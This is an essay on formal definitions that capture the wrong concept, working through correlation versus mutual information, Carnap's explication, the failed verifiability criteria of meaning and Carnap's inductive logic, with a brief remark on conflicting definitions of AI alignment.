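# Premature formalizations that captured the wrong concept

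## How a precise definition can capture the wrong concept

Formalizing a concept means replacing an informal idea with an exact definition in logic, mathematics or code. Scientists do this often, and it usually helps, because an exact definition lets people calculate, prove theorems and settle disputes that ordinary words leave open. Researchers have tried to formalize meaning, evidence, intelligence, common sense, randomness and privacy, and more recently an AI system's readiness to accept correction. Sometimes an exact definition captures the wrong concept, and researchers then study that concept instead of the one they meant to study. A formalization is premature when people adopt it while the informal concept is still too unclear, or too much a mixture of several concepts, for anyone to check whether the definition fits.

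Correlation is precisely defined, but it can miss dependence between two quantities because it measures how closely they follow a straight line. Let X be −1, 0 or 1, each with probability 1/3, and let Y be X squared. X completely determines Y, yet their correlation is exactly zero. The average of X is 0, and the average of X times Y is the average of X cubed, which is also 0, so both the covariance and the correlation are zero.

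Mutual information, which goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon, gives a different answer. It measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, in bits. Before Y is known, the uncertainty about X is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If Y is 0, X must be 0 and no uncertainty remains. If Y is 1, which happens two times in three, X could still be −1 or 1, and one bit remains. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.67 bits, so their mutual information is about 0.92 bits. Correlation is exact and measures something real, but it does not measure how much you can learn about Y from X.

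John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, illustrates this lesson with an invented story. Telephone engineers must ensure that the signal an enemy can pick up contains no information about a secret message. They design for zero correlation, but the enemy still reads the messages. They then solve the problem by using Shannon's measure of information.

One reader replied that mutual information errs in the opposite direction. Suppose a large random number and its successor are each run through a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles an input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly undo it. The two outputs share a great deal of mutual information, because unlimited computing power could recover the number from either. But if the number is thrown away, nobody with a real computer will find the link. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about Shannon's theory as a whole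 in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Under that theory, AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games from their rules alone, learned almost nothing, because the rules and the training procedure are both simple to describe. They propose a new measure for observers with limited computing power.

Mutual information also ignores how close a guess is to the true value. For a number from 1 to 10, "it is even" and "it is above 5" each give one bit. But someone who hears "above 5" can guess 8 and miss by at most 2, while someone who hears "even" can guess 6 and miss by as much as 4. The phrase "how much X tells you about Y" doesn't specify who "you" are or what you want the information for. An engineer guarding against an attacker of unknown computing power is right to require zero mutual information, even if that is stricter than necessary, but someone choosing training data for a model needs a different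 measure.

### Carnap's method of explication

In the 1940s, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap named this kind of replacement "explication". An exact concept, the explicatum, replaces an informal one, the explicandum. In the example above, "how much X tells you about Y" is the explicandum, and correlation and mutual information are rival explicata. Carnap gave his fullest account in a 1950 book that applied the method to probability.

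Carnap judged an explicatum by four criteria, which Österblom (2025), in *Broadening Explication*, examines in detail:

- Similarity: people can use the explicatum in most cases where they used the explicandum, though Carnap permitted "considerable differences".
- Exactness: explicit rules of use give the explicatum a place in a connected system of scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: the explicatum helps to state many general laws or, in logic, many theorems.
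- Simplicity: the explicatum is as simple as the other three criteria allow.

Carnap's favourite illustration was the word "fish", which once covered whales and seals. Zoologists replaced the everyday concept with one that Carnap calls *piscis*, which covers only cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills throughout life. They could have stayed closer to ordinary usage by including whales, but animals that merely live in water share few other properties, so biologists can make few generalizations about them. Carnap thought it well worth excluding whales to get a concept that supports more generalizations.

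Exactness may have contributed nothing here. Brun (2015) points out in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* that *piscis* would be an improvement even if it were just as vague as "fish", because the gain came from moving the boundary. Carnap also knew of the reverse case, in which psychologists defined a quantity by an exact description of tests, found no laws connecting it with anything else, and dropped it. Elsewhere he called greater precision "the only essential requirement", and interpreters still disagree about which criterion should take priority. Österblom resists the popular view that exactness matters only as a means to fruitfulness.

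Before applying any of the four criteria, one must make the explicandum "at least practically clear", a step Carnap thought philosophers very often skip. Because exact terms are not yet available, one does this informally, by giving examples of the uses one means and those one does not. Someone explicating "true" might say that they mean the word as it applies to statements and reports, not to friends or democracies. Premature formalization begins when people skip this step or cannot finish it.

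### Similarity, fruitfulness and the charge of changing the subject

Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, argue that two of Carnap's four criteria, similarity and fruitfulness, conflict. A formalization has to resemble its target, or it formalizes something else. It should also reveal something that the informal concept did not, and it can do so only where the two differ. Dutilh Novaes and Reck call this the paradox of adequate formalization. It descends from the older paradox of analysis, which says that a correct analysis of a concept cannot be informative because it only repeats the concept. Carnap avoided the older paradox by requiring similarity instead of identity.

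If that is right, a mismatch proves little by itself. Dutilh Novaes and Reck draw on the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 review of studies comparing the predictions of simple formulas with those of trained professionals. In a typical study, counsellors predicted the grades of college freshmen after a 45-minute interview, with access to school grades, several aptitude tests and a four-page personal statement. A formula that used only the school grades and one test did better than 11 of the 14 counsellors, so ignoring most of what they thought relevant was not a defect.

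But anyone could compare the predictions with the actual grades at the end of the year. A formula can differ greatly from expert intuition when an independent outcome will show which was right. Definitions of "meaningful" or "intelligent" have no such outcome, and people must check them mostly against the informal concept. Similarity to that concept should therefore count for more than Carnap's general remarks suggest.

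In 1963, the philosopher Peter Strawson objected that people puzzled by an ordinary concept want to understand that concept, and that giving them a scientific substitute is "to change the subject" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*). He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs, and that nobody blames a bacteriologist for using a finer instrument.

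Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, rightly finds this reply inadequate. Strawson's puzzled people have a problem about the pocketknife itself, whereas the bacteriologist, whom nobody blames, never did. Maher offers a better defence: explication can help with the original question indirectly. Trying to state a question exactly often exposes a gap in it. For example, the philosopher Jean Nicod claimed that a law of the form "All F are G" becomes more probable with evidence of something that is both F and G. Trying to formalize this claim soon shows that the answer depends on what else one already knows, which Nicod did not specify. Also, if an explicatum has matched the ordinary concept in known cases, there is some reason to trust it in a disputed one. And one can translate a formal proof back into ordinary words to see whether it still convinces.

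All three kinds of help require someone to keep comparing the precise definition with the ordinary concept. Strawson's objection therefore has most force where a field has stopped doing so, and little where everyone knows that the subject has changed and why. Botanists, as Brun notes, count aubergines and bananas as berries but not strawberries. This does no harm unless someone applies the botanical definition to cooking.

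### Three kinds of misfit

A definition can be too narrow, leaving out things the concept covers, too wide, letting in things it excludes, or both. Dutilh Novaes and Reck give the standard first-order axioms of arithmetic as an example of both. The axioms are too wide because structures other than the ordinary counting numbers also satisfy them, and too narrow because some truths about the ordinary numbers do not follow from them. Mathematicians use the axioms anyway. Carnap held that being too wide is the more serious fault, but Brun doubts that this is true in general, since good explicata often cover more than the concepts they replace. The scientific notion of velocity, for instance, includes a velocity of zero.

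The widest possible definition is trivial because everything satisfies it. A definition so narrow that nothing satisfies it is also trivial. Triviality is often a sign that the explicandum, the informal concept being defined, mixes different concepts, as with "confirm". Evidence E normally raises the probability of any claim that entails E, so E confirms "E and H", where H is any hypothesis, such as that the moon is hollow. It also seems that whatever confirms a claim confirms what follows from it. Since H follows from "E and H", E confirms H, which means that any evidence confirms any hypothesis.

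The argument uses "confirms" in two senses. The opening step is sound if the word means "raises the probability of", and the step about consequences is sound if it means "makes highly probable", but no single sense supports both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap used this distinction to dissolve a triviality result of the philosopher Carl Hempel's, and admitted that he had blurred it himself in parts of the 1950 book.

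The remaining misfit, and the hardest to notice, is a definition that picks out a different concept that agrees with the intended one in familiar cases. Correlation, used as a definition of dependence, is an example. When two quantities jointly follow a normal distribution, their mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. One is zero exactly when the other is, and mutual information rises as the correlation strengthens. A statistician who had seen only such data would have no reason to distinguish the two concepts.

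A measurable stand-in like this is called a proxy. Ordinary use may never reach the cases where a proxy and the concept diverge, but optimization pressure, the systematic search for whatever scores best on a definition, tends to find them. An engineer looking for the cheapest design with zero correlation has no reason to avoid one whose signal is the square of the message, and an enemy looking for leaks will think to check for squares.

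### Premature, incomplete or merely false

A definition can fall short without being premature. An incomplete definition covers part of a concept, and people can see what it leaves out. Aristotle's formal system of syllogisms covered only arguments with two premises and sentences of a few forms, such as "All A is B". His general definition of a deductive argument was much wider, so anyone who compared the two could tell what was missing.

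With other definitions, the claim that they will serve their purpose is false, even if, as Carnap held, an explicatum itself can only be more or less satisfactory. One example is zero correlation as a test of secrecy. The engineers in the fable knew what secrecy was, and they could have refuted the test with three values of X on the day someone proposed it.

Nobody can check whether a premature definition fits the concept, because nobody has settled what would count as a fit. Maher describes two ways an explication can fail. The explicatum (the precise replacement) may not serve the purposes of the explicandum (the original concept), or the explicator may not have distinguished between several concepts that the word could mean. Prematurity involves the second failure. It is a fault in timing, so a premature definition might still turn out, by luck, to be a good one.

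When the informal concept being formalized is unclear, critics of a definition suffer as much as its defenders. Before defining truth, the logician Alfred Tarski stated a condition that any definition had to meet: it must imply that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for every other sentence of the language. Both supporters and opponents could test his definition against that condition. In 1990, John Etchemendy argued that Tarski's separate definition of logical consequence misses the intuitive notion, but he did not say exactly what that notion was. Dutilh Novaes and Reck think this considerably hampered the later debate.

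Evidence that a definition was premature should come, as far as possible, from the time when people adopted it, since hindsight makes failures look foreseeable. Competent users of the word may have disagreed about plain cases because they meant different things by it, or nobody may have written down any cases that the definition must include or exclude. How people later respond to a proposed counterexample is also evidence. If they cannot agree whether it is one, they probably never had the same concept in mind. If they agree at once and start repairing the definition, it was more likely wrong but not premature, and stating it precisely helped them find the error.

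For contrast, Brun reconstructs how one might arrive at the mineralogist's scale of hardness. The first step is to state the purpose, which is to identify minerals easily and robustly. The second is to gather test cases (diamond must come out harder than most minerals, and talc not hard at all) and structural requirements (if A is harder than B, then B is not harder than A). The definition comes last, and it says that one mineral is harder than another if the first leaves a visible scratch on the second. Some minerals resist scratching differently on different faces, but because the purpose has been stated, anyone can judge that this hardly matters.

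Researchers currently define "alignment" and "values" in conflicting ways. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) collects some definitions on which an aligned system acts in accordance with human values, and others on which it pursues the goals its designers intended. These can conflict, because designers can intend things that most people do not value. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) finds that some papers use "values" to cover mismatched objectives, which researchers define mainly by what they can induce or probe. An exact metric for "values" based on this usage would probably be premature.

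A definition can yield many theorems and still capture the wrong concept. Carnap described a fruitful concept as one that supports many general statements, but this standard is easy to meet in mathematics, where almost any exact definition has provable consequences. Correlation has a rich and useful theory, yet zero correlation between a secret and what an observer sees does not guarantee secrecy. When people defend a definition as fruitful, it matters whether the results served the purpose for which people wanted the informal concept.

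## The verifiability criterion of meaning

In the early 1920s the philosopher Moritz Schlick moved to Vienna, where a group of philosophers, scientists and mathematicians began to meet around him. They called themselves the Vienna Circle, and Carnap became a leading member. They wanted a test of meaning that every scientific statement would pass and every metaphysical statement would fail. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer, who attended their meetings in 1933, describes the idea behind the test in his introduction to the anthology *Logical Positivism* (1959). In their view, meaningful statements fall into two classes. Some are analytic, meaning their truth depends only on what the words mean, as in logic and mathematics. The rest are claims of fact, which experience must be able to test. Talk about the Absolute or the destiny of man falls into neither class, so it states nothing true or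 false, though it may express an attitude to life.

Kant and other philosophers had attacked metaphysics before the Circle did. Kant argued that human understanding loses itself in contradictions when it goes beyond possible experience. His objection concerned what people can know, whereas the Circle objected that metaphysical sentences have no meaning. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), Ayer explains that a metaphysician can answer an objection about knowledge, since claims that do not follow from sensory evidence may still be true, and the metaphysician can always profess to know them by intellectual intuition. This answer fails if the sentences have no meaning, because there is then nothing to know.

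Ayer's standard example of nonsense was a remark he had picked at random from a book by the idealist philosopher F. H. Bradley: "the Absolute enters into, but is itself incapable of, evolution and progress". The Circle's followers also criticized ideas closer to science, such as the "vital forces" of some theories of life. But the test had to admit statements that nobody had yet checked. Ayer called the statement that there are mountains on the far side of the moon verifiable in principle, because he knew which observations would settle it, even though no rocket in 1936 could take anyone there to look.

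### Conclusive proof and conclusive refutation

The earliest version of the test took its form from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* (1921). Wittgenstein held that every factual statement consists of elementary statements joined by "and" and "not". A set of n elementary statements has 2ⁿ possible combinations of true and false, and the meaning of a compound statement depends only on which combinations make it true. Wittgenstein did not say what the elementary statements were. The Circle took them to be reports of observations and summed up the result in the slogan "the meaning of a proposition is its method of verification". According to the encyclopedia article *Verifiability Principle*, Friedrich Waismann, a member of the Circle, first stated the principle explicitly in 1930.

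The members soon disagreed about what an observation report describes. If it describes private sensations, nobody can check anyone else's reports, and it is hard to see how people communicate. If it describes public events, it is no longer beyond doubt. Later attempts to define the criterion mostly left this dispute aside and dealt with the logical relation between a meaningful sentence and the reports.

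Hempel traced the series of attempts to state the criterion in *Problems and changes in the empiricist criterion of meaning* (1950). He defined an observation sentence as one that says a named object has, or lacks, some directly observable characteristic. "The largest dinosaur on exhibit in New York had a blue tongue" qualifies because someone in the right place could have seen the tongue's color. Under the Circle's original version, a sentence has empirical meaning if it is not analytic and follows logically from some finite, consistent set of observation sentences.

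Scientific laws fail the test of conclusive verification. "Arsenic is poisonous" covers an unlimited number of cases, so no finite set of observations entails it. Schlick accepted that laws were therefore nonsense, but called them an important kind of nonsense. Ayer thought the word "important" was only a hedge. He added that statements about the remote past also fail, since evidence can make them at most highly probable.

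Under the test, a sentence can also have meaning while its denial has none. "Something is red" follows from a single observation, so it has meaning, but its denial, "Nothing is red", is a universal claim and has none. This is absurd on the Circle's own understanding of meaning, because if a sentence can be true or false, so can its denial.

Karl Popper, a critic of the Circle, proposed that a scientific statement must be one that observations could refute. He wanted to separate science from other subjects, but one can also try his condition as a test of meaning. Laws now pass, because one harmless dose of arsenic would refute the claim that all arsenic is poisonous. Claims that something exists still fail if no unsuccessful search could refute them. In Ayer's example, it is meaningful to say that there are no abominable snowmen, since finding one would refute this, but not that there are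 some, since no search can prove that none exist anywhere. Ayer also doubted that any refutation is conclusive, because an observation counts against a hypothesis only if the conditions were as the observer assumed, and that assumption may be wrong.

An obvious repair is to accept any sentence that observations could either prove or refute. *Verificationism* (2011), a set of course notes from the University of Notre Dame, draws on Scott Soames's history of analytic philosophy for three kinds of sentence that defeat this version:

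- Sentences that mix "all" and "some", such as "Every substance has some solvent". To prove this, one would have to examine every substance. To refute it, one would have to find a substance that no solvent dissolves, which means trying every possible solvent.
- Sentences with "most", such as "Most ravens are black". No number of ravens settles this unless one also knows that there are no others.
- Sentences about things nobody can observe, such as electrons. Physicists believe in electrons because they explain what we observe, but no set of observations entails a statement about electrons or its denial.

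Statements such as "Most ravens are black" can pass the test if it allows extra premises that have already passed. "These are all the ravens" passes, because another raven would refute it, and together with a count of the black ones it shows whether most ravens are black. But statements about electrons still fail, and no one in the Vienna Circle was willing to call physics meaningless along with Bradley's metaphysics.

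### Ayer's first definition and Berlin's conditional

Ayer dropped the requirement that observations prove or refute a statement, and required only that some observation be relevant to its truth. In 1936 he made this precise by defining a statement S as meaningful if one can deduce an observation statement from S together with certain other premises, but not from those other premises alone.

Ayer's definition allows extra premises because scientific hypotheses seldom predict anything on their own. Hempel's example is the hypothesis that the agent of tuberculosis is rod-shaped. To deduce that someone looking through a microscope will see rods, one needs many further assumptions, including the theory of the microscope. Similarly, "This consists of H₂O molecules" entails nothing observable by itself, but together with the premise "Whatever consists of H₂O molecules boils at 100 °C", it entails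 that this will boil at 100 °C. The definition therefore admits statements about molecules and electrons, and it deals with "most" and with mixed sentences in a similar way.

The Oxford philosopher Isaiah Berlin saw that the definition does not restrict the extra premises. "The Absolute is lazy" and "If the Absolute is lazy, this is white" together entail the observation statement "This is white", which the second premise does not entail alone. "The Absolute is lazy" is therefore meaningful under the definition. The same conditional, "if S then O", works for any statement S and any observation statement O, so every statement qualifies as meaningful. The premise about the Absolute has the same form as the one that connects molecules with boiling.

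In the 1946 second edition of his book, Ayer cited Berlin and conceded that his criterion "allows meaning to any statement whatsoever". He noted that a test based on refutation has the same problem if it allows extra premises, since S and "if S then not O" together are incompatible with O. Banning extra premises would exclude hypothetical statements from science, so he tried to restrict which premises could be used.

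### Ayer's second definition and Church's refutation

The 1946 definition has two levels:

- A statement is directly verifiable if it is an observation statement, or if together with one or more observation statements it entails a further observation statement that they do not entail alone.
- A statement is indirectly verifiable if together with certain other premises it entails a directly verifiable statement that they do not entail alone. Each of these other premises must be analytic, directly verifiable, or independently shown to be indirectly verifiable.

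A meaningful statement must be analytic or verifiable in one of these ways. Ayer allowed analytic premises so that a scientific theory could come with a "dictionary" translating its terms into observable ones, which he said metaphysicians do not supply. As it stands, Berlin's conditional, "If the Absolute is lazy, this is white," no longer qualifies as a premise, because it is not analytic and adding it to a set of observation statements yields no new observation.

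The logician Alonzo Church found a more elaborate sentence that does work, and published it in a short review, *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic* (1949). He assumed only that there are three observation statements, none of which entails another. Let p be "the lamp is lit", q "the bell is ringing" and r "the window is open". Let s be any statement at all, such as "the Absolute is lazy". Now consider the compound statement C:

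(not-p and q) or (r and not-s)

In words, either the lamp is unlit and the bell is ringing, or the window is open and the Absolute is not lazy.

1. C is directly verifiable. Combine it with p. Since the lamp is lit, the left half of C is false, so the right half must be true, and r follows. But p alone does not entail r.
2. Now combine C with s. Since the Absolute is lazy, the right half of C is false, so the left half must be true, and q follows.
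3. Suppose that C alone does not entail q. Then s, with a directly verifiable premise, entails an observation statement that the premise does not entail alone. So s is indirectly verifiable.
4. Suppose instead that C alone does entail q. Whatever makes the right half of C true makes C true, so "r and not-s" also entails q. This means that not-s, combined with the observation statement r, entails q. Since r alone does not entail q, not-s is directly verifiable.

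Therefore, for any statement s, either s or its denial passes the test. A statement is meaningful if and only if its denial is, so every statement is meaningful.

The argument does not need that last assumption for the sentences Ayer most wanted to exclude. Step 4 applies only if "r and not-s" entails q, so that the denial of s has consequences for bells and windows. "The Absolute is not lazy" has no such consequences, so step 3 applies and "The Absolute is lazy" passes. The same argument, with "The Absolute is not lazy" as s, shows that this sentence passes too.

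### Hempel's conjunction and the end of the search

Hempel had a simpler objection. If one can deduce a statement from S with permitted premises, one can also deduce it from "S and N", whatever N is. So "This is red and the Absolute is lazy" passes Ayer's second test because "This is red" does. A test based on refutation has the same fault. A black swan refutes "All swans are white and the Absolute is perfect", so the whole sentence counts as meaningful.

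The Notre Dame notes develop this into another proof of triviality. Suppose that a sentence is meaningful exactly when it is true or false, and that "This is red" is true. The conjunction "This is red and the Absolute is lazy" is meaningful, so it is true or false. If it is true, "The Absolute is lazy" is true. If it is false, "The Absolute is lazy" must be false, because "This is red" is true. Either way, "The Absolute is lazy" is true or false, and therefore meaningful.

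Students in one of Hempel's seminars found a possible reply. The rules of logic apply only to statements, which are true or false, so if N is nonsense, nobody may apply those rules to a compound that contains it. In remarks he added to the reprint of his essay in *Logical Positivism*, Hempel accepted this reply as a defense of the tests that required conclusive proof or refutation. One could also try it against Berlin and Church, since both apply ordinary logical rules to "The Absolute is lazy". But under Ayer's definitions, whether a sentence is meaningful depends on what follows from it. If we must know that a sentence is meaningful before we may deduce anything from it, we cannot use these definitions to find out whether it is.

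By 1950 Hempel thought it "useless to continue the search" for a criterion of meaning that tests single sentences of ordinary language by their deductive relations to observation sentences. He expected every such criterion to be too narrow, too wide or both. He proposed designing an artificial language that had no way to form sentences about the Absolute, and counting a sentence as meaningful if it could be translated into that language.

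This moved the problem from sentences to words, and some legitimate scientific words were hard to admit. One might define "x has a temperature of c degrees" as "if a thermometer touches x, it shows c". But in standard logic, an "if–then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so an object that no thermometer touches would have every temperature at once.

### Carnap's retreats

Carnap had already avoided the difficulty about temperature in an essay published in 1936 and 1937. Instead of defining the word, he gave a rule for using it, which he called a reduction sentence: if a thermometer is touching x, then x has a temperature of c degrees exactly when the thermometer shows c. This rule gives the word only a partial meaning, because it leaves open the temperature of objects that no thermometer is touching. Scientists can extend that meaning by adding rules for other instruments.

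*Testability and Meaning* also weakened the criterion itself. Carnap replaced verification with confirmability or testability, and set out several requirements of different strictness, each suited to a different language. The choice among them was a practical matter. He begins the discussion of meaning in the second part of the essay by saying that he does not aim to defend empiricism against metaphysicians. A criterion offered as a practical choice is harder to refute, but a metaphysician can decline it without making a mistake.

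In 1956 Carnap turned to the theoretical terms of advanced physics, which reduction sentences do not capture well. Roughly, he counted a term as significant if some sentence containing it and no other non-logical term affects a prediction about something observable. A sentence was then significant if its terms were. Lutz (2014), in *Carnap on Empirical Significance*, finds that both of Carnap's criteria for terms, the one based on reduction sentences and the one from 1956, are almost trivial. They also have no clear connection with the significance of sentences, which the Circle had set out to define.

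By the time of the reprint, Hempel doubted the idea of a sharp boundary as well as the definitions, and wrote that the idea had "lost its promise and fertility as an explicandum". He argued that however one restricts the rules for introducing terms, significance belongs to whole systems of sentences, roughly to theories, and hardly to single sentences. He recommended replacing the boundary with properties that come in degrees, such as a system's simplicity, its power to explain and predict, and how well the evidence confirms it.

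### Whether the criterion described meaning at all

The later philosophers Brian Skyrms and Elliott Sober, both quoted in *Vindicating the verifiability criterion* (Leitgeb 2023), think the positivists described something real but gave it the wrong name. Skyrms wrote in 1984 that the positivists had confused what we can know with what we can mean. Sober separates meaning from testability using the sentence "undetectable angels exist". No observation could test this sentence, but unlike with gibberish, we know what it says and how it is logically related to other statements, and we can discuss whether anyone could know it.

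The positivists' own practice supports the diagnosis. Ayer dismissed the old dispute over whether reality is one substance or many, arguing that neither side could imagine an observation that would help settle it. But to agree with him, a reader has to understand the dispute well enough to see that no observation bears on it.

Skyrms and Sober can also explain why conjunctions caused so much trouble. A definition of meaning should exclude "This is red and the Absolute is lazy", because half of it is gibberish, but a definition of testability should include it, because seeing that the thing is green refutes the whole sentence.

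But the diagnosis does not account for what Berlin and Church proved. Both arguments still work with "Undetectable angels exist" in place of "The Absolute is lazy". Ayer's two definitions make every statement testable, so they fail as definitions of testability too. Even if Ayer had said from the start that he was defining testability, he would have needed something other than unrestricted deduction to define it.

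Opponents objected that the criterion does not seem to pass its own test. It is not an observable fact that people use "meaningful" in this way, since they commonly apply the word to metaphysics. Ayer could answer that he was proposing a definition and had never claimed to report ordinary usage. In 1946 he granted that "meaning" has several proper senses and claimed to define only one of them, "literal" meaning, which a statement must have to be true or false.

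In 1959 Ayer described more exactly what the Vienna Circle had done. Its members identified conditions that informative statements of fact satisfy. They then proposed that only these statements and analytic ones should count as true or false, and that only statements capable of truth or falsehood should count as meaningful. Ayer wrote of the conclusion that metaphysical statements are neither true nor false that "it does not follow unless one makes it follow". He still saw some use in making it follow, since it stopped people from treating the metaphysician as a superior kind of scientist. But he admitted that it could also blind them to what was interesting in metaphysics. By 1973 he required only that a metaphysical theory have some explanatory value.

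Ayer's account separates three concepts that the Circle had put under one word: being informative about observable facts, being true or false, and being intelligible. The Circle knew which scientific sentences it wanted to keep. When critics showed that a definition excluded a law of nature or a claim about electrons, nearly everyone agreed that this was a counterexample and tried to repair the definition. By the standard suggested earlier, the definitions that failed on these cases were wrong but not premature. Everyone in the Circle also wanted to exclude "The Absolute is lazy", but they had not settled whether it was uninformative, neither true nor false, or unintelligible. The formalization was premature in that respect, and even a definition that handled every scientific example correctly would have left the question open.

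### What the defenders have recovered

In *Criteria of Empirical Significance*, Lutz (2013) shows that many of the criteria, including ones by Ayer, Popper, Marian Przełęcki, Patrick Suppes and David Lewis, form a coherent whole. Several are equivalent or closely related, although their inventors argued for them on different grounds. Lewis, for example, appealed to ordinary language, and Suppes to scientific practice. An argument for one of two equivalent criteria is also an argument for the other. Lutz therefore argues against the common view that the long series of failed criteria is evidence that the original notion was too vague to be useful.

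In his study of Carnap, Lutz likewise finds the criteria for sentences usable. Three of them, verifiability, falsifiability and translatability, become equivalent under the assumptions of Carnap's method for dividing a theory into two parts. One part gives the theory's observable content by stating that something plays the roles the theory describes. The other part, which Carnap treated as analytic, states that if anything plays those roles, the theory is true. Lutz concludes that metaphysics becomes analytic on this approach. This result puts metaphysics in the same class as mathematics, whereas the Circle had wanted to show that it was nonsense.

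Convergence among independent proposals is good evidence that their inventors had the same concept in mind, but that concept may not be meaning. *Empirical Significance, Predictive Power, and Explication* agrees that philosophers gave up the search for a criterion for poor reasons, but it objects that even the most advanced criteria equate significance with predictive power and so rule out some legitimate vocabulary.

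According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer*, Ayer continued to believe that meaning and evidence are closely connected, but thought that a foolproof criterion would have to wait for a satisfactory account of confirmation. Leitgeb begins with such an account that Carnap helped make standard: B confirms A if learning B raises the probability of A, and disconfirms A if learning B lowers that probability.

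Leitgeb takes his notion of meaning from dynamic semantics, a branch of linguistics in which the meaning of a sentence is the change it makes to the beliefs of someone who accepts it. Suppose someone who knows tennis hears that Carlos Alcaraz won 35 out of 50 drop shots at a tournament. They become more confident that he won 35 out of 50 attempts to make the ball fall just behind the net. Someone who has no idea what a drop shot is may accept the same sentence and change no other belief, in which case the sentence is not meaningful to them in Leitgeb's sense.

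The definitions start from a language, a set of "old" sentences that a community already understands, and a set of probability functions, each representing degrees of belief that a rational member of the community might have. Let A be a new sentence.

- A is confirmable or disconfirmable if, for some old sentence B and some probability function P in the set, P(A given B) differs from P(A).
- A is meaningful if, for some old sentence B and some P in the set, P(B given A) differs from P(B).

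The verifiability criterion then follows as a theorem. P(B given A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A), so learning A raises the probability of B exactly when P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B). That condition is symmetric, so learning A raises the probability of B exactly when learning B raises the probability of A. The same holds for lowering. A sentence is therefore meaningful if and only if it is confirmable or disconfirmable. The proof uses only the definitions, the axioms of probability and elementary logic.

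The definition does not count every sentence as meaningful. Suppose every function in the set gives a sentence q probability 1/2 and treats it as independent of all the old sentences. Learning q then changes none of their probabilities, so q is meaningless. But let p be an old sentence with probability 1/2. The conjunction "q and p" has probability 1/4, which rises to 1/2 when one learns p, so the conjunction is meaningful. This is Hempel's objection again. Leitgeb accepts the result because his definition concerns whether a sentence can make a difference to a listener, and a conjunction can do that even if one half of it cannot. He also accepts that an explanation of what a drop shot is would be meaningless to tennis fans, because they are already certain of what it tells them.

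Leitgeb admits that under his criterion a sentence is meaningful only relative to a choice of language, old sentences and probability functions. For the Vienna Circle, no thermometer reading would have changed the probability of Bradley's remark about the Absolute, so the remark was meaningless. But an Oxford idealist of Bradley's day might have thought it more probable after reading a description of biological or cultural evolution, and to that idealist it was meaningful. As Skyrms put it, "One man's metaphysics may be another man's empirically meaningful proposition". Leitgeb says his criterion lacks the normative force the Circle had hoped for, and he doubts that it could separate respectable science from everything else without further assumptions.

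The criterion relies mainly on those assumptions to exclude sentences. If the set contained every function that obeys the axioms of probability, then for "The Absolute is lazy" and any logically independent observation sentence, it would contain a function that assigns probability 1/2 to both being true and 1/2 to both being false. On that function, learning that the Absolute is lazy would raise the probability of the observation sentence from 1/2 to 1, so "The Absolute is lazy" would count as meaningful. In effect, such a function represents someone who is certain of Berlin's conditional. Leitgeb recognizes the parallel with Ayer's extra premises and replies that the set of functions is a parameter that users of the criterion must choose. This answers the charge of triviality, but the Circle had wanted a criterion to use against people who would choose differently. Leitgeb suggests that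 Carnap would have tried to rule out the idealists' probabilities by limiting the degrees of belief a rational person may have before any evidence comes in.

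## Carnap's inductive logic

Ayer thought that a foolproof criterion of meaning would have to wait for a satisfactory account of confirmation. Carnap had started work on one in the early 1940s and continued until his death in 1970. He began by separating two things that people call probability. One is a long-run frequency, such as the proportion of smokers who develop lung cancer, which people find by observation. The other is the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis. In *On Inductive Logic*, Carnap (1945) calls this support the degree of confirmation and writes it as c(h, e), where h is the hypothesis and e is the evidence.

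Carnap wanted logic alone to determine c(h, e), the degree to which evidence e confirms hypothesis h. If e entails h, then h is true in every possible case in which e is true, and one can establish this without observing the world. Carnap treated confirmation as partial entailment, so if c(h, e) is 3/4, then h is true in three quarters of the possible cases in which e is true. Scientists have to observe whether e is true, but they can calculate c(h, e) by logic alone. However, "three quarters of the cases" has no definite meaning until someone decides how much weight to give each case.

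### Weighing the possible cases

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* illustrates Carnap's method with a world of four individuals, a, b, c and d, and one predicate, B, which might mean "is blue". A state-description says of each individual whether it is B, so there are 2⁴ = 16 of them. A structure-description says only how many individuals are B, so there are five. Carnap assigned the weights in three steps:

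1. Every state-description gets a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. The weight of any other sentence is the total weight of the state-descriptions in which it is true, and c(h, e) is the weight of "e and h" divided by the weight of e.
2. State-descriptions that differ only in which individual is which get equal weights, because logic should not favour one individual over another.
3. All structure-descriptions get equal weights.

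Together these rules determine a single function, which Carnap called c*. In the world of four individuals, they give these weights:

| Individuals that are B | Number of state-descriptions | Weight of the structure-description | Weight of each state-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/5 | 1/20 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/5 | 1/30 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/5 | 1/20 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

Suppose a and b turn out to be B. Four state-descriptions agree with this evidence. In one, c and d are both B (weight 1/5), in two, only one of the pair is B (1/20 each), and in the last, neither is (1/30). These weights add up to 1/3. The state-descriptions in which c is B have a total weight of 1/5 + 1/20 = 1/4. Dividing 1/4 by 1/3 gives 3/4 as the probability that c is B. This probability was 1/2 before any observation and 2/3 after observing a alone, so c* allows learning from experience. The probability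 rises because a state-description in which all four individuals are alike gets six times the weight of one with a two-two split.

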